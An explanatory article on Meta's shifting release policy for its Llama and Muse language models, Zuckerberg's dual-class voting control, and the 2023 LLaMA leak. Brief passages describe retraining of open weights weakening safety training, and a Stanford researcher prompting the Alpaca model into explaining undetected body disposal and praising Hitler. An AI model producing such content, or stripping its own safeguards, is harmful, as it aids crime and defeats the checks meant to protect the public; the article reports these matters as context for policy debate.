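# Meta's open and closed AI models under Mark Zuckerberg's voting control

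## What has Meta released, and in what sense was it open?

Meta Platforms, the American company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, builds large language models, which are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and can write text and code, answer questions and carry out tasks on a computer. Its best-known series is Llama, which began in February 2023. The Muse series followed in April 2026 and comes from Meta Superintelligence Labs, an AI division that Meta formed in June 2025 under Alexandr Wang. Meta has let the public download some of these models and has kept others on its own servers.

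Meta's release policy has changed direction three times. The first Llama model went only to researchers. From July 2023, Meta gave later Llama models to almost anyone who wanted them. In April 2026 it kept its new flagship model to itself, and between August and October 2026 it began to publish models again, though not its best. Throughout, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, held more than half of the shareholder votes while owning about a seventh of the shares. Did that majority make the reversals possible, or would Meta have made the same changes under the same pressures with an ordinary board and scattered owners? If the votes were decisive, public access to some of the world's most widely used AI models has depended on one person's judgment. Otherwise, competition, cost and risk explain the changes, and a different ownership structure would have made little difference.

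### Weights and what their holder can do

A language model consists of a fixed scheme of arithmetic and a very large set of numbers, called weights, that the arithmetic uses. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them a little at a time until the model predicts text well. The weights contain nearly everything the model has learned, so anyone who has them and the fairly short program that describes the arithmetic has the model. Developers also call the weights parameters and use their number as a rough measure of a model's size.

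A model's weights are stored in one or more computer files. Muse Glimmer, a small model that Meta published in August 2026, has 30 billion parameters, which need about 55 gigabytes of memory at the usual two bytes each. Meta's engineers reduced this to less than 20 gigabytes, partly by storing each weight in four bits. According to SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026), the result runs on a personal computer with one consumer graphics card. Muse Spark Open, a much larger model that followed in October, has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). Even so, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes it running on two Apple desktop machines with up to 512 gigabytes of memory each.

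A closed model runs only on its developer's servers, and people and programs send it requests through an app or a paid interface. For example, Meta charges $0.10 per million tokens sent and $0.50 per million received for Muse Ember, a small model from November 2026 (*Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model*, 2026). Meta receives the requests, sets the price, and can turn a customer away. It can also replace or retire the model without its customers' agreement.

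Someone who holds the weights doesn't need Meta for any of this. The model can run without an internet connection, on documents that never leave the building. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* describes this as Glimmer's appeal to companies that care about privacy and control of their data. If the licence allows it, other firms can rent the model out in competition with Meta. Seven hosting services offered Muse Spark Open on the day it was released. The holder can also train the model further, which changes the weights. In PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), Meta's engineers pointed developers to a tool that can do this with worked examples or by rewarding the model for good results.

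The same freedom extends to a model's safeguards. A developer that runs its own model can add filters, which are separate programs that check what goes in and what comes out, but these are not part of the published weights. PyTorch explains that Meta therefore gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training before publishing it, because the model would have to resist misuse on its own. Safety training is stored in the weights, so a person who can retrain the weights can also weaken it. Muse Wonder Full, a closed model of October 2026, shows how much may depend on the filters. Riley (2026), in *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models*, reports that Meta could not rule out that this model would reach Meta's high-risk threshold for chemical and biological threats without protective measures. With the measures, which include both safety training and filters, Meta rated the risk moderate or lower.

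### Why publication is permanent

Meta can withdraw a closed model at any time, but it cannot withdraw weights that people have already downloaded. Each copy works without contact with Meta, and making another costs almost nothing. Meta could delete its page on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and ask other sites to remove their copies, but it cannot delete files on private disks.

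The law gives Meta little help in recalling models it has released. According to Baseten, one of the companies that host Meta's models, Glimmer carries the Apache 2.0 licence, a standard software licence that allows commercial use, alteration and redistribution. Its copyright permission is perpetual and irrevocable. Copies have begun to circulate. The Hugging Face user arpecious, for example, offers a model under a new name, *Optime 30B*, with Glimmer's documentation attached. The Llama licences are tighter and let Meta end the rights of a user who breaks the terms, but Meta can do little to enforce them against someone it cannot find.

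None of this commits Meta to anything about its next model, whose weights are a trade secret until Meta uploads them. A developer can publish the weights of a closed model later, but it cannot take back weights it has already published, even if its owners or directors change their minds. When Meta kept Muse Spark closed, the Llama models stayed in circulation, and Meta's developer site continued to list Llama 3 and Llama 4 beside the Muse models. Meta released version 1.2 of Muse Spark as a closed model in August 2026, then published the weights of a version of it in October.

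### Four kinds of release

Meta has released its language models in four ways.

- Closed. Outsiders use the model through Meta's apps or paid interface and never receive the weights. Muse Spark began like this.
- Researcher-only. Meta sends the weights to applicants it approves, for research and not for business. It chose this for the first LLaMA.
- Open weights under a restrictive licence. Anybody who accepts the licence may download, run and alter the model, but the licence shuts out certain users or uses. Llama 2, 3 and 4 belong here, and so does Muse Spark Open.
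- Open source. Anybody may download the model, and the licence lets every person use it, change it and pass it on for any purpose. Among Meta's main language models only Muse Glimmer fits.

"Open-weight" covers the last two. Meta and many journalists have also called both "open source". The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that has maintained the Open Source Definition, a ten-point test for software licences, since 1998, has long objected to this.

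The dispute began with Llama 2. Its licence was generous by industry standards, since it allowed commercial use without payment, but Tech Newsday's *Meta’s Llama 2 license falls short of open source definition* (2023) identified two restrictions. Nobody could use Llama 2 to train other language models, and a company whose product had more than 700 million monthly users needed special permission from Meta. Points 5 and 6 of the Definition forbid a licence to discriminate against persons or groups, or against fields of endeavour. The user limit excludes a group (in effect, Meta's largest rivals), and the ban on training other models excludes a field. The Open Source Initiative's *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source* says Meta had mistaken open source for "resources available to some users under some conditions".

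Meta has replied over the years that definitions written for ordinary software do not fit AI models, and that no agreed definition for AI exists. Meta has a point, because a program's author writes its source code and can edit it by hand, whereas a file of weights is produced from training data and training code that the developer may never show anyone. The Open Source Initiative acknowledged this difficulty in its first protest, and in October 2024 it adopted a separate Open Source AI Definition, which requires the training code and a detailed account of the data along with the weights. But the complaint about Llama concerns only the licence, so Meta's reply does not answer it. The Initiative's *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source* points out that the Llama 3 licences fail the older software definition, so the newer one is not needed to judge them.

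Later licences loosened some terms and tightened others. From Llama 3.1 on, Meta let developers use its models to train others, provided the new model's name began with "Llama". With Llama 4, it withheld the licence for multimodal models (those that handle images as well as text) from people and companies based in the European Union. A commenter on the Open Source Initiative's forum quoted that clause as fresh proof that the "open source" label was wrong.

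The distinction made little difference to a hospital or a small software firm outside Europe, which could do nearly everything with Llama that it could have done with an open-source model. The exclusions mattered most to European developers in 2025 and to rivals with 700 million users, of which there are only a handful. The distinction also affects who controls the terms. Meta wrote Llama's licence and could rewrite it for each version, whereas Apache 2.0 is a public text that Meta did not draft.

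Muse Glimmer's licence clearly passes the Initiative's test. The model's training was less open, because Meta used data generated by its closed Muse Spark models. Muse Spark Open is released under Meta's own Muse Model License, which Meta says lets "many developers" use the model for free. This licence has the same defect as Llama's, because it doesn't give every developer free use.

### The releases in order

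Meta's main language-model releases since 2023 run as follows, with the three reversals in the last column.

| Date | Model | Who could get the weights | Terms | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February 2023 | LLaMA | Researchers whom Meta approved | Non-commercial research | |
| 3 March 2023 | LLaMA, leaked | Anyone with the file-sharing link | None; Meta had not agreed to it | |
| 18 July 2023 | Llama 2 | Anyone who accepted the licence | Restrictive licence, commercial use allowed | First: to open weights |
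| 18 April 2024 | Llama 3 | Anyone who accepted the licence | Restrictive licence | |
| 23 July 2024 | Llama 3.1 | Anyone who accepted the licence | Restrictive licence | |
| 5 April 2025 | Llama 4 | Anyone who accepted the licence, outside the EU | Restrictive licence | |
| 8 April 2026 | Muse Spark | Nobody outside Meta | Closed | Second: to a closed flagship |
| 10 August 2026 | Muse Glimmer | Anyone | Open source (Apache 2.0) | Third begins: partial reopening |
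| 2 September 2026 | Muse Spark 1.3 | Nobody at launch | Closed; Meta undecided on publishing | |
| 12 October 2026 | Muse Wonder | Nobody outside Meta | Closed | |
| 15 October 2026 | Muse Spark Open | Anyone who accepts the licence | Restrictive licence | Third continues |
| 9 November 2026 | Muse Ember | Meta sells access only | Paid interface | |

LLaMA leaked to the public in March 2023, but Meta did not choose this, so the leak does not count as a change of policy. Meta first reversed its policy more than four months later, in July, when it made Llama 2 available to the public.

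Meta's decision to stop publishing its flagship model's weights is harder to date. Llama 4 was the last model in the open series, and its successor came a year later. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* presented that successor on 8 April 2026 as the first of a new family. *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, described it as a pivot away from the open-weight strategy. Meta made the decision at some point between the two releases, and the launch date shows only when the public learned of it.

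Meta returned to open weights in steps. Glimmer was the first model it had published in more than a year, and Davison (2026), in *Meta launches open AI model*, noted its permissive licence and modest size. Meta already planned to open Muse Spark 1.2. It then released version 1.3 through its coding product and paid interface (Meta, *Introducing Muse Spark 1.3*, 2026). Constantin (2026) reported that day, in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, that Meta still meant to publish the weights of 1.2 but had not decided whether to publish those of 1.3. Meta published the 1.2 weights on 15 October under the name Muse Spark Open.

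*Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* (Chen, 2026) rightly qualifies the reversal. Three days earlier, Meta had launched Muse Wonder, a family that it says can compete at the technological frontier (Fried, 2026, *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic*). Meta kept Wonder closed, and the model it gave away in October was an older one, behind both Muse Spark 1.3 and Wonder. Llama 3.1, by contrast, was the best model Meta had in service when it was released.

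Muse Ember, Meta's newest model as of early December 2026, launched as a paid service. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports Wang's description of the current policy. Meta "generally" does not open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons, but wants to keep offering good open alternatives. Because the policy applies only "generally", Meta can make exceptions for particular models.

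## How does Zuckerberg control Meta with about a seventh of its shares?

Zuckerberg controls Meta because nearly all his shares are Class B, which carry ten votes each, while almost all other shareholders' shares are Class A, which carry one. Class A shares trade on the Nasdaq. Class B shares have no public market, and nearly all of them belong to Zuckerberg. Both classes have the same claim on Meta's money, so they earn the same dividend per share. The arrangement is more than a decade older than Meta's first Llama model.

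### The arithmetic of ten votes a share

Suppose a company has A Class A shares and B Class B shares, and its founder holds b of the Class B shares. Shareholders then have A + 10B votes in all, and the founder casts 10b of them:

founder's share of the votes = 10b / (A + 10B)

Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), which Meta sent to shareholders before their annual meeting, lists 2,196,045,588 Class A shares and 342,377,716 Class B shares on 1 April 2026. Each Class A share carries one vote, and each Class B share carries ten. Zuckerberg held 341,823,978 of the Class B shares, which gave him 3,418,239,780 of 5,619,822,748 votes, or 60.8%. He also voted 639,347 Class A shares that belong to a non-profit, too few to change the rounded figure. The shares he voted made up 13.5% of Meta's stock.

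| Holder | Class A shares | Class B shares | Share of all stock | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark Zuckerberg | 639,347 | 341,823,978 | 13.5% | 60.8% |
| BlackRock | 157,849,942 | 0 | 6.2% | 2.8% |
| FMR (Fidelity) | 134,555,687 | 0 | 5.3% | 2.4% |
| Everyone else | 1,903,000,612 | 553,738 | 75.0% | 34.0% |

BlackRock and FMR, two large investment managers, reported their holdings in 2024 and 2025, so their rows are approximate. BlackRock had nearly half as many shares as Zuckerberg but less than a twentieth of his votes.

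Each Class B share carries ten votes and each Class A share carries one, so Class B holds a majority of the votes as long as there are fewer than ten Class A shares for every Class B share. Class B must therefore make up more than one eleventh of all shares, or about 9.1%. In April 2026 it made up 13.5%.

When Zuckerberg sells a Class B share to an outsider, it becomes a Class A share, so he loses ten votes and the buyer gains one. On the April 2026 figures, he could sell about 110 million shares, nearly a third of his holding, before his share of the votes fell to 50%.

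Zuckerberg's share of the votes has grown over the past decade even though he holds fewer shares. In *United Food and Commercial Workers Union v. Zuckerberg*, a Delaware court opinion, Laster (2020) put Zuckerberg's 2015 stake at about 419 million Class B shares and 53.8% of the votes. By 2026 he had about 77 million fewer Class B shares but seven percentage points more of the votes, mainly because other early holders sold. Each Class B share they sold went from ten votes to one, which reduced the total number of votes and so raised the percentage held by anyone who kept Class B stock. The court's figures imply a total of about 7.8 billion votes in 2015, which had fallen to 5.6 billion by 2026.

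Zuckerberg's share of the vote rises slightly at shareholder meetings because some outside shareholders do not vote. He held about 66% of the votes present at the 27 May meeting, based on the attendance Meta (2026) reported.

### What a majority of the votes can do

Meta's shareholders elect the whole board every year. The candidates with the most votes win, and withholding a vote doesn't affect the result. Because the two share classes vote together, any twelve candidates Zuckerberg supported would beat any twelve he didn't. Every other item on the 2026 ballot, including a proposal for one vote per share, needed a majority of the votes cast for or against it, so he could pass or defeat any of them alone.

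Zuckerberg does not have to wait for an annual meeting to use his votes. Under Facebook's *Restated Certificate of Incorporation* (2012), the company's charter, only the board, the chief executive, the president or the chair may call a special meeting of shareholders, and Zuckerberg is both chief executive and chair. As long as Class B shares hold a majority of the votes, shareholders can also act by written consent, which means that holders of enough votes sign a document instead of meeting, and they can remove a director without giving a reason.

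These terms stayed the same when Facebook became Meta in October 2021 and filed a new charter. Meta (2021) told investors that the name change did not affect their rights. H2O's *Amended & Restated Certificate of Incorporation of Meta Platforms, Inc*, part of a law casebook, describes the new charter as the same as the old one except for the name.

Outside shareholders can veto a few decisions, all of them about money. For example, holders of Class A stock vote separately if Meta wants to pay the two classes different dividends or divide its assets unequally between them if it closes down. The charter gives these shareholders no similar veto over how Meta earns its profits.

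### Controlled-company status

Nasdaq treats a listed company as a "controlled company" when one person, group or other company holds more than half of the votes for directors. Such a company need not have a majority of independent directors, a compensation committee or an independent process for nominating directors. Meta qualifies for all three exemptions but uses none. Eleven of its twelve nominees in 2026 counted as independent, and a committee of independent directors sets executive pay and recommends candidates for the board.

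The board may not nominate anyone whom that committee has not recommended, so Zuckerberg cannot choose the board's candidates by himself. But the committee's members need his votes to keep their seats, and Meta's bylaws allow any shareholder, including him, to nominate rival candidates. Nasdaq's definition of independence concerns relationships that would interfere with a director's judgement, such as business ties to the company, and not whose votes elected the director.

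Meta could also easily reverse its decision to decline the exemptions. The decision rests on its *Corporate Governance Guidelines* (2025), which can be changed and do not override the charter or Delaware law.

### How the arrangement could end

Meta's charter sets no date for its ten-vote Class B shares to become one-vote shares. Some companies' charters have a "sunset" clause that turns all shares into one-vote shares after a number of years or when the founder leaves. At Meta, all Class B shares convert together only if the holders of most of them choose a date or an event for the conversion, and Zuckerberg controls that decision.

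Individual Class B shares convert when their holder requests it or transfers them, but the charter makes broad exceptions. Zuckerberg can pass shares to his wife, parents, siblings, children and later descendants, to trusts for their benefit, or to companies that he and they own, without the shares losing their ten votes. After his death, his estate and then his family could hold the shares on the same terms. A charity can also receive Class B shares if it agrees that they will convert when the donor dies. Pledging shares as security for a loan does not convert them, but they would normally convert if the lender seized them. Zuckerberg has pledged 12 million shares, about 3.5% of his Class B stock.

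If Class B did lose its majority, a board that Zuckerberg had elected could still keep control for more than a year. Meta would change automatically to a staggered board, with directors in three groups serving three-year terms and only one group up for election each year. The directors then in office would decide who belonged to which group. Shareholders could remove a director only for cause (roughly, serious misconduct), could no longer act by written consent, and could not fill vacancies. On a board of twelve, a new majority of shareholders could win four seats at the first annual meeting and four more, enough for a majority of the board, at the second.

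Class B shareholders' veto over a sale or merger of the company would last even longer. It ends when Class B falls below 35% of the votes, which would happen when Class B makes up about 5% of all shares.

### From votes to a model release

Shareholders never vote on whether to publish a model's weights. Meta is a Delaware corporation, and under both state law and its charter, the board of directors manages the company or directs those who do. In practice the board appoints executives, who serve at its discretion, and leaves them to run the business. Zuckerberg is the chief executive, and Wang runs the division that makes the Muse models. Publishing weights is a management decision, and a chief executive who owned no shares would have the same authority to make it.

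Meta's directors could reserve decisions about releasing models for themselves. The board's risk and strategy committee reviews technology and product development with management and makes recommendations, and its audit and privacy committee oversees whether products, including generative AI, comply with the law. The duties Meta lists for these two committees do not include approving a model's release.

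Zuckerberg's votes matter when someone with authority over him objects to a decision. If a majority of directors opposed giving a model away, they could order him to stop and dismiss him as chief executive if he refused. At a company with many small shareholders, the dispute would probably end there, unless the directors' critics could persuade enough shareholders to replace them. At Meta, Zuckerberg could sign a written consent that removed the directors and elected others, who could then reinstate him and publish the model.

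Directors know this before any dispute begins, so he may never have to do it. This makes the effect of his control hard to observe, because a board that raises no objection to a release may agree with it or may see no point in objecting.

Delaware courts require Zuckerberg to cast his votes formally. In 2013 Facebook's board approved pay for its outside directors, who held six of its eight seats, and a shareholder sued. Zuckerberg, who received none of this pay, swore in an affidavit and a deposition that he approved of it. The company argued that his approval should settle the matter because he held a majority of the votes. Bouchard (2015) rejected this argument in *Espinoza v. Zuckerberg*, ruling that even a shareholder with a majority must vote at a meeting or sign a written consent, partly so that other shareholders can learn what he has done. Zuckerberg's opinion as a shareholder therefore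 has no legal force until he votes. When he decides to publish or withhold a model, he acts as chief executive, under authority from the board.

### Zuckerberg's case for control

On a call with investors in April 2016, Zuckerberg defended his control by naming decisions that might have gone wrong without it (Griffith, 2016, *Mark Zuckerberg Controls Facebook and He Intends to Keep It That Way*). In 2006 Yahoo offered about $1 billion for Facebook, and without control he would probably have faced pressure to accept. In 2012 shareholders wanted the company to earn money from mobile phones quickly, but it improved the product before adding more advertising. That year he also bought Instagram for $1 billion, which many people thought was too much at the time.

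The Yahoo example shows how much was at stake, since Facebook was worth hundreds of times the offer by 2016. But Facebook was still a private company in 2006, so the pressure to sell would have come from colleagues and early investors, not from the stock market. All three examples are also successes, and Zuckerberg's votes would have protected bad decisions equally well. Griffith noted that two years of excellent results had made the argument easy to make.

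Zuckerberg described his control as protecting decisions that others would have blocked. That argument explains Meta's model releases only if some directors or shareholders would have stopped one.

### The Class C plan of 2016

Zuckerberg made this case for control while asking for a way to keep it. He had promised to give away most of his wealth, and in 2015 he planned to donate $2 billion to $3 billion of stock every year. Facebook's general counsel calculated that Zuckerberg could donate only $3 billion to $4 billion in total before losing his voting majority, and suggested copying Google, which had created shares with no votes. Laster recounts these events from a later shareholder complaint, whose claims the court had to assume were true at that stage and which were never tested at trial.

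Under the plan, every shareholder would receive two new nonvoting Class C shares for each share they already held. Each of the resulting three shares would be worth about a third as much as the original. Zuckerberg could then sell or give away two thirds of his stake without losing any votes. Class B would still need about one eleventh of the voting shares to keep its majority, but voting shares would make up only a third of all stock. Class B could therefore in principle keep its majority with one thirty-third of all stock, or about 3%.

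The plan required amending the charter, which needed the approval of both the board and the shareholders. Zuckerberg could carry the shareholder vote himself, so he needed only the board's approval. The board appointed a committee of three directors, Marc Andreessen, Erskine Bowles and Susan Desmond-Hellmann, to negotiate with him. He refused to let Class A holders vote separately, and the committee accepted this. The committee's financial adviser thought those holders would be unlikely to approve the plan.

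Meanwhile, Andreessen was texting Zuckerberg about the committee's discussions. During one call he told Zuckerberg which arguments were failing, and when one succeeded he wrote "NOW WE'RE COOKING WITH GAS". The court later called these messages "facially dubious back-channel communications" (quoted in Hogan Lovells' *United Food Com Workers Union v. Zuckerberg*).

The committee did obtain some concessions. Zuckerberg agreed to a kind of sunset, under which his shares would lose their extra votes if he left the company. The condition was loose, because he could keep the votes while running only one main division or while on leave to work in government. The charter has no such sunset, so outside shareholders lost this protection when the plan failed and have had no equivalent since.

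The board approved the plan in April 2016, and shareholders began to sue within days of the announcement. *File Stamped Facebook Complaint* (2016) objected that the plan was a "fait accompli" because the public shareholders had no separate vote. In June the plan won by about 5.1 billion votes to 1.5 billion, but without Zuckerberg's votes it would have lost by 1.5 billion to about 453 million.

Facebook agreed not to change its share structure while the lawsuit over the plan continued. The plaintiffs, who included Amalgamated Bank and a Swedish state pension fund, wanted the court to forbid the change permanently. The trial was due to start on 26 September 2017, and Fox Business' *Facebook Abandons Plans to Change Share Structure, Avoiding Lawsuit* (2017) reported that Zuckerberg was due to testify. Five days before the trial was due to start, he asked the board to drop the plan, and the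 board agreed.

Zuckerberg said he dropped the plan for Class C shares because Facebook's stock had risen so much that he could fund his philanthropy for at least 20 years and still keep control (BNN Bloomberg, *Facebook abandons new share class after lawsuit*). This is plausible, because a higher price let him give the same amount of money with fewer shares. But the price had been rising for months, and he withdrew the plan only when he was about to face questions in court. The lawsuit probably decided the timing, while the share price made it easier for him to give way. KTMC, a law firm that represented the Swedish fund, argued that without Class C shares he would one day have to stop giving or surrender control, but nine years later he has had to do neither.

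The episode cost Facebook about $90 million, including $68.7 million for the plaintiffs' lawyers. A union pension fund then sued Zuckerberg and several directors to recover the money for the company. Laster dismissed the case because the fund had not first asked the board to sue. The Delaware Supreme Court agreed, according to Justia's *United Food and Commercial Workers Union v. Zuckerberg*.

The Class C plan got past the board and a shareholders' vote, but then came under pressure in court. The court could intervene because Zuckerberg stood to gain something no other shareholder would, the ability to sell most of his stake and keep control. Delaware judges examine such conflicts of interest closely. For ordinary business decisions, they presume that directors acted in good faith and with adequate information. A decision to publish or withhold a model's weights would normally count as an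 ordinary business decision, since any profit or loss reaches all shareholders in proportion to their shares. A shareholder who sued over one would have to show that Zuckerberg or the directors had a private interest in it or had acted in bad faith.

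## Why was the first LLaMA limited to researchers, and what did the leak change?

Meta limited its first LLaMA model to researchers because it feared misuse, and because the public had mocked a model the company had released freely three months earlier. A week later, on 3 March 2023, someone posted LLaMA's weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Meta released the next version to the public in July. The leak probably sped up that decision, but Meta's AI researchers already wanted to publish LLaMA openly before any version had left the company.

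### A small model trained on public data

*LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) described four models, with about 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. Earlier research had worked out which combination of model size and amount of training text gives the best result for a fixed training budget. Meta's team did not follow that formula because it leaves out the cost of running the model afterwards. A small model needs extra training to match a larger one, but it costs less to run. The recommended amount for a model with 10 billion parameters was about 200 billion tokens of text. Meta trained its 7-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens and found that it was still improving.

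The 13-billion-parameter model beat OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, on most tests. It scored higher on five of the seven common-sense reasoning tests for which the paper gives both models' results. The 65-billion model was roughly level with the best models from Google and its sister company DeepMind, but trailed them by a few points on a broad exam of academic subjects. Meta took its rivals' scores from their own papers. For the leak, the models' size mattered more than small differences in test scores, because the 13-billion model could run on a single data-centre graphics processor.

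About two thirds of the training text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and another 15% from C4, a cleaned-up version of the same archive. The rest came from computer code, Wikipedia, books, scientific papers and a question-and-answer site. The team used only publicly available data that was "compatible with open sourcing", so its choice of data already left room to publish the model.

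Training the largest model took about three weeks on 2,048 processors, or roughly a million processor-hours. Anyone who obtained the weights got the trained model without paying to train it.

### The reasons for the restriction

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 under a licence that allowed research but not commercial use. The company would judge applications case by case from academics, people in government and civil society, and industrial research laboratories. Meta's announcement, *Introducing LLaMA*, said these limits were meant to "maintain integrity and prevent misuse". It also presented the release as a way to widen access, since few researchers could afford to train or run such models, and this slowed work on their bias, offensive output and false statements.

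Meta's researchers had reason to be careful after releasing Galactica, a language model for science, in November 2022. Its training data included 48 million scientific papers, but its public demo invented references and wrote fluently about the benefits of eating crushed glass. Meta took the demo down after three days, though The Conversation noted that the model's code stayed available. Asked later why researchers had to fill in a form to get LLaMA, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, pointed to Galactica and said people "threw vitriol at our face". Joelle Pineau, who led AI research at Meta, told VentureBeat (2023) that with hindsight Meta would have managed Galactica's release, and that it had applied the lessons to its next models.

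Galactica doesn't fully explain why Meta limited LLaMA to researchers, because Meta had shared a large model with researchers before. In 2022 it offered them a language model called OPT, along with the notes and logbooks from its training. UC Irvine's *Meta’s Challenge to OpenAI* reports that outside academics praised this. After the LLaMA leak, a Meta spokesperson told Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* that the company had shared LLaMA in the same way as its earlier large language models. By that account, the application form was Meta's usual practice, and Galactica's open demonstration was the exception.

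People inside Meta also disagreed about how to release the model, according to people familiar with the argument who spoke to The New York Times (2023). LeCun's colleagues in Paris had a model nearly ready, then named Genesis, and asked permission to release it as open source. The legal and policy teams resisted, reminding Zuckerberg of the years of criticism after the 2016 US election and warning that Meta would be blamed if people misused the model. Jennifer Newstead, the chief legal officer, told him that an open approach could draw the attention of regulators who were already pursuing the company. In late January 2023 Zuckerberg told his executives that he would reorganise parts of Meta around AI, and he wanted a project out quickly. Meta renamed Genesis LLaMA and sent it to 4,000 outside researchers.

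The restricted release was a compromise. It let the Paris team share its weights with other scientists, while the lawyers could say that Meta had chosen who received them.

### How the weights escaped

Limiting access to researchers depended on thousands of people not sharing the files. Meta sent approved applicants a link to download the weights and, according to Reddit comments summarised by The Decoder, asked few questions first.

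The 4chan post of 3 March offered the models as a torrent, which lets people download pieces of a file from one another's computers, with no central copy that a company can get deleted. Matthew Di Ferrante, an engineer who could compare the leaked files with the official ones, told The Verge that they matched (*Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online*).

Shawn Presser, an independent researcher who had earlier compiled Books3, one of the book collections in LLaMA's training data, then made the files much easier to get. In an interview transcript posted under his user name, he recalls that the torrent was going to take more than 16 hours, so he looked through what had already downloaded and found the leaker's own download link (shawwn, 2023). The link still worked, and he could use it to download the weights from Meta's servers at high speed. Presser publicised it, and Meta shut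 it off within two hours. He spent about the next 90 minutes copying everything to a storage service with free downloads, then changed his download script to point there. His page on the code-sharing site GitHub listed the four models' total size as 219 gigabytes (shawwn).

Presser thought that the leaker was an approved applicant, not a Meta employee, and that Meta could probably identify the person from the link. Meta would not discuss the leak's origin with The Verge. It acknowledged only that some people had tried to get around the approval process, and said its release strategy still balanced responsibility and openness. Fortune (2023) reported that Meta would not give up its open research practices.

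Meta tried to contain the files, and Vice found it requesting takedowns within days. On 20 March an agent for Meta (2023) sent GitHub a copyright notice against Presser's page and other users' copies of it, and GitHub applied the notice to all 403. The pages offered a script that fetched the weights from elsewhere, so removing the pages made LLaMA harder to find but did not affect the torrent.

### What outsiders built in a few weeks

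Stella Biderman, who directs the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI, told The Verge that most people did not own hardware that could run the largest model. Programmers reduced the memory it needed by storing each weight less precisely, as Meta later did with Muse Glimmer. With 65 billion weights, the model needs about 130 gigabytes at the usual two bytes a weight. At one byte it needs 65, which fits on one 80-gigabyte data-centre processor. By 5 March a user had reported running it this way on a rented machine for $1.50 an hour.

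Four days later, *Meta's LLaMA 4-bit chatbot guide for language model hackers and engineer* (cedrickchee, 2023) covered graphics cards with as little as 6 gigabytes of memory. At four bits per weight, the smallest LLaMA takes up less than 3.5 gigabytes. The programmer Georgi Gerganov's llama.cpp, also from March, ran LLaMA on a computer's main processor instead of a graphics card, so an ordinary laptop was enough. In April, Justine (2023), who worked on a faster way for llama.cpp to load the weights, still told new users to request them from Meta.

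LLaMA continued whatever text a user typed, and Meta had not trained it to hold a conversation. For less than $600, a Stanford team further trained the smallest LLaMA to follow instructions, using 52,000 example instructions with answers that an OpenAI model had written. Most of the money went to generating the examples, and the training took three hours on eight processors. In the team's own comparison, the resulting model, Alpaca, followed instructions about as well as the OpenAI model.

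Alpaca also produced the kind of output the lawyers had feared. According to a New York Times report carried by the NZ Herald, the Stanford researcher Moussa Doumbouya got it to explain how to dispose of a dead body without being detected and to write in support of Hitler's views. In a private chat, he compared public distribution to leaving a grenade in a grocery store. Stanford took its demo offline, and Tatsunori Hashimoto, who led the project, cited growing concern about misuse.

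VentureBeat reported that Stanford had obtained the LLaMA weights it used for Alpaca through Meta's own programme. Although Alpaca is often counted as a result of the leak, the project could have gone ahead without it. The leak allowed people whom Meta had never approved to repeat Stanford's work and improve on it. By the end of May, *Big Tech Isn't Prepared for A.I.'s Next Chapter* (Schneier and Waldo, 2023) described programmers creating and running such models on laptops.

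### The senators' letter

On 6 June 2023 Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote to Zuckerberg as the leaders of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023). They accepted that open models help researchers find flaws and keep a few companies from dominating AI. But they complained that Meta should have expected the weights to spread and appeared to have made no meaningful assessment of the risk. They argued that a developer can update a model on its own servers when people abuse it, but criminals can keep using a published one.

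In the letter, the senators asked Zuckerberg nine questions and set a deadline of 15 June. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved and by what criteria, who had taken part in the decision, and what Meta had done to trace the copies. They also asked whether Meta had considered giving researchers remote access instead of the files, and whether it had a rule for when a model is too capable to release. Two questions were about the use of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp users' data.

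The senators were right about the risk of spread, since Meta had given complete copies to thousands of people and could not recover them. Their comparison with ChatGPT was weaker, because ChatGPT was a finished product trained to refuse some requests, while LLaMA was a model for researchers to build on. Their example was a note from a supposed son begging for money, which LLaMA wrote and ChatGPT refused to write. The misuse they could cite after three months was also modest. People had used LLaMA to write Tinder profiles and automate conversations there, and Stanford had withdrawn Alpaca.

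Whatever Meta may have replied, it went on to release its models more openly, publishing Llama 2 exactly six weeks after the date of the letter.

### Did the leak cause the opening?

The leak did not force Meta to publish anything more. Llama 2 had new weights, which Meta could have kept on its own servers, as OpenAI did. If the leak caused Meta to release them, it did so by changing what people at Meta thought.

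Many people at Meta already favored open release before the leak. LeCun says that when Zuckerberg recruited him in 2013 to found Meta's AI laboratory, his first question was whether it could publish its work as open source, and that Zuckerberg told him not to worry. Goldman (2024), in *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama*, adds that Meta had released Galactica and the laboratory's earlier models openly. OPT, the choice of training data for LLaMA and the Paris team's request to publish LLaMA are also part of Meta's long record of openness before March 2023, so the restriction on LLaMA was in part a step back.

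Yet the same record shows that the advocates lost the argument over LLaMA before winning it over Llama 2. Goldman, whose account relies heavily on LeCun, attributes the change to demand. The number of developers and companies that wanted the leaked model surprised Meta's leaders. A law firm, for instance, could train it for legal work and own the result, and a health company could keep control of its patients' data. People wrote directly to Zuckerberg, LeCun and the chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, and the leaders began holding weekly calls on whether to open the next version.

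Pineau also changed her position, but not because of the leak alone. In April, a month after the leak, she defended LLaMA's restricted release, telling VentureBeat that going "totally open" was not responsible "today". By the summer, she and LeCun were both pressing for a wide release of Llama 2.

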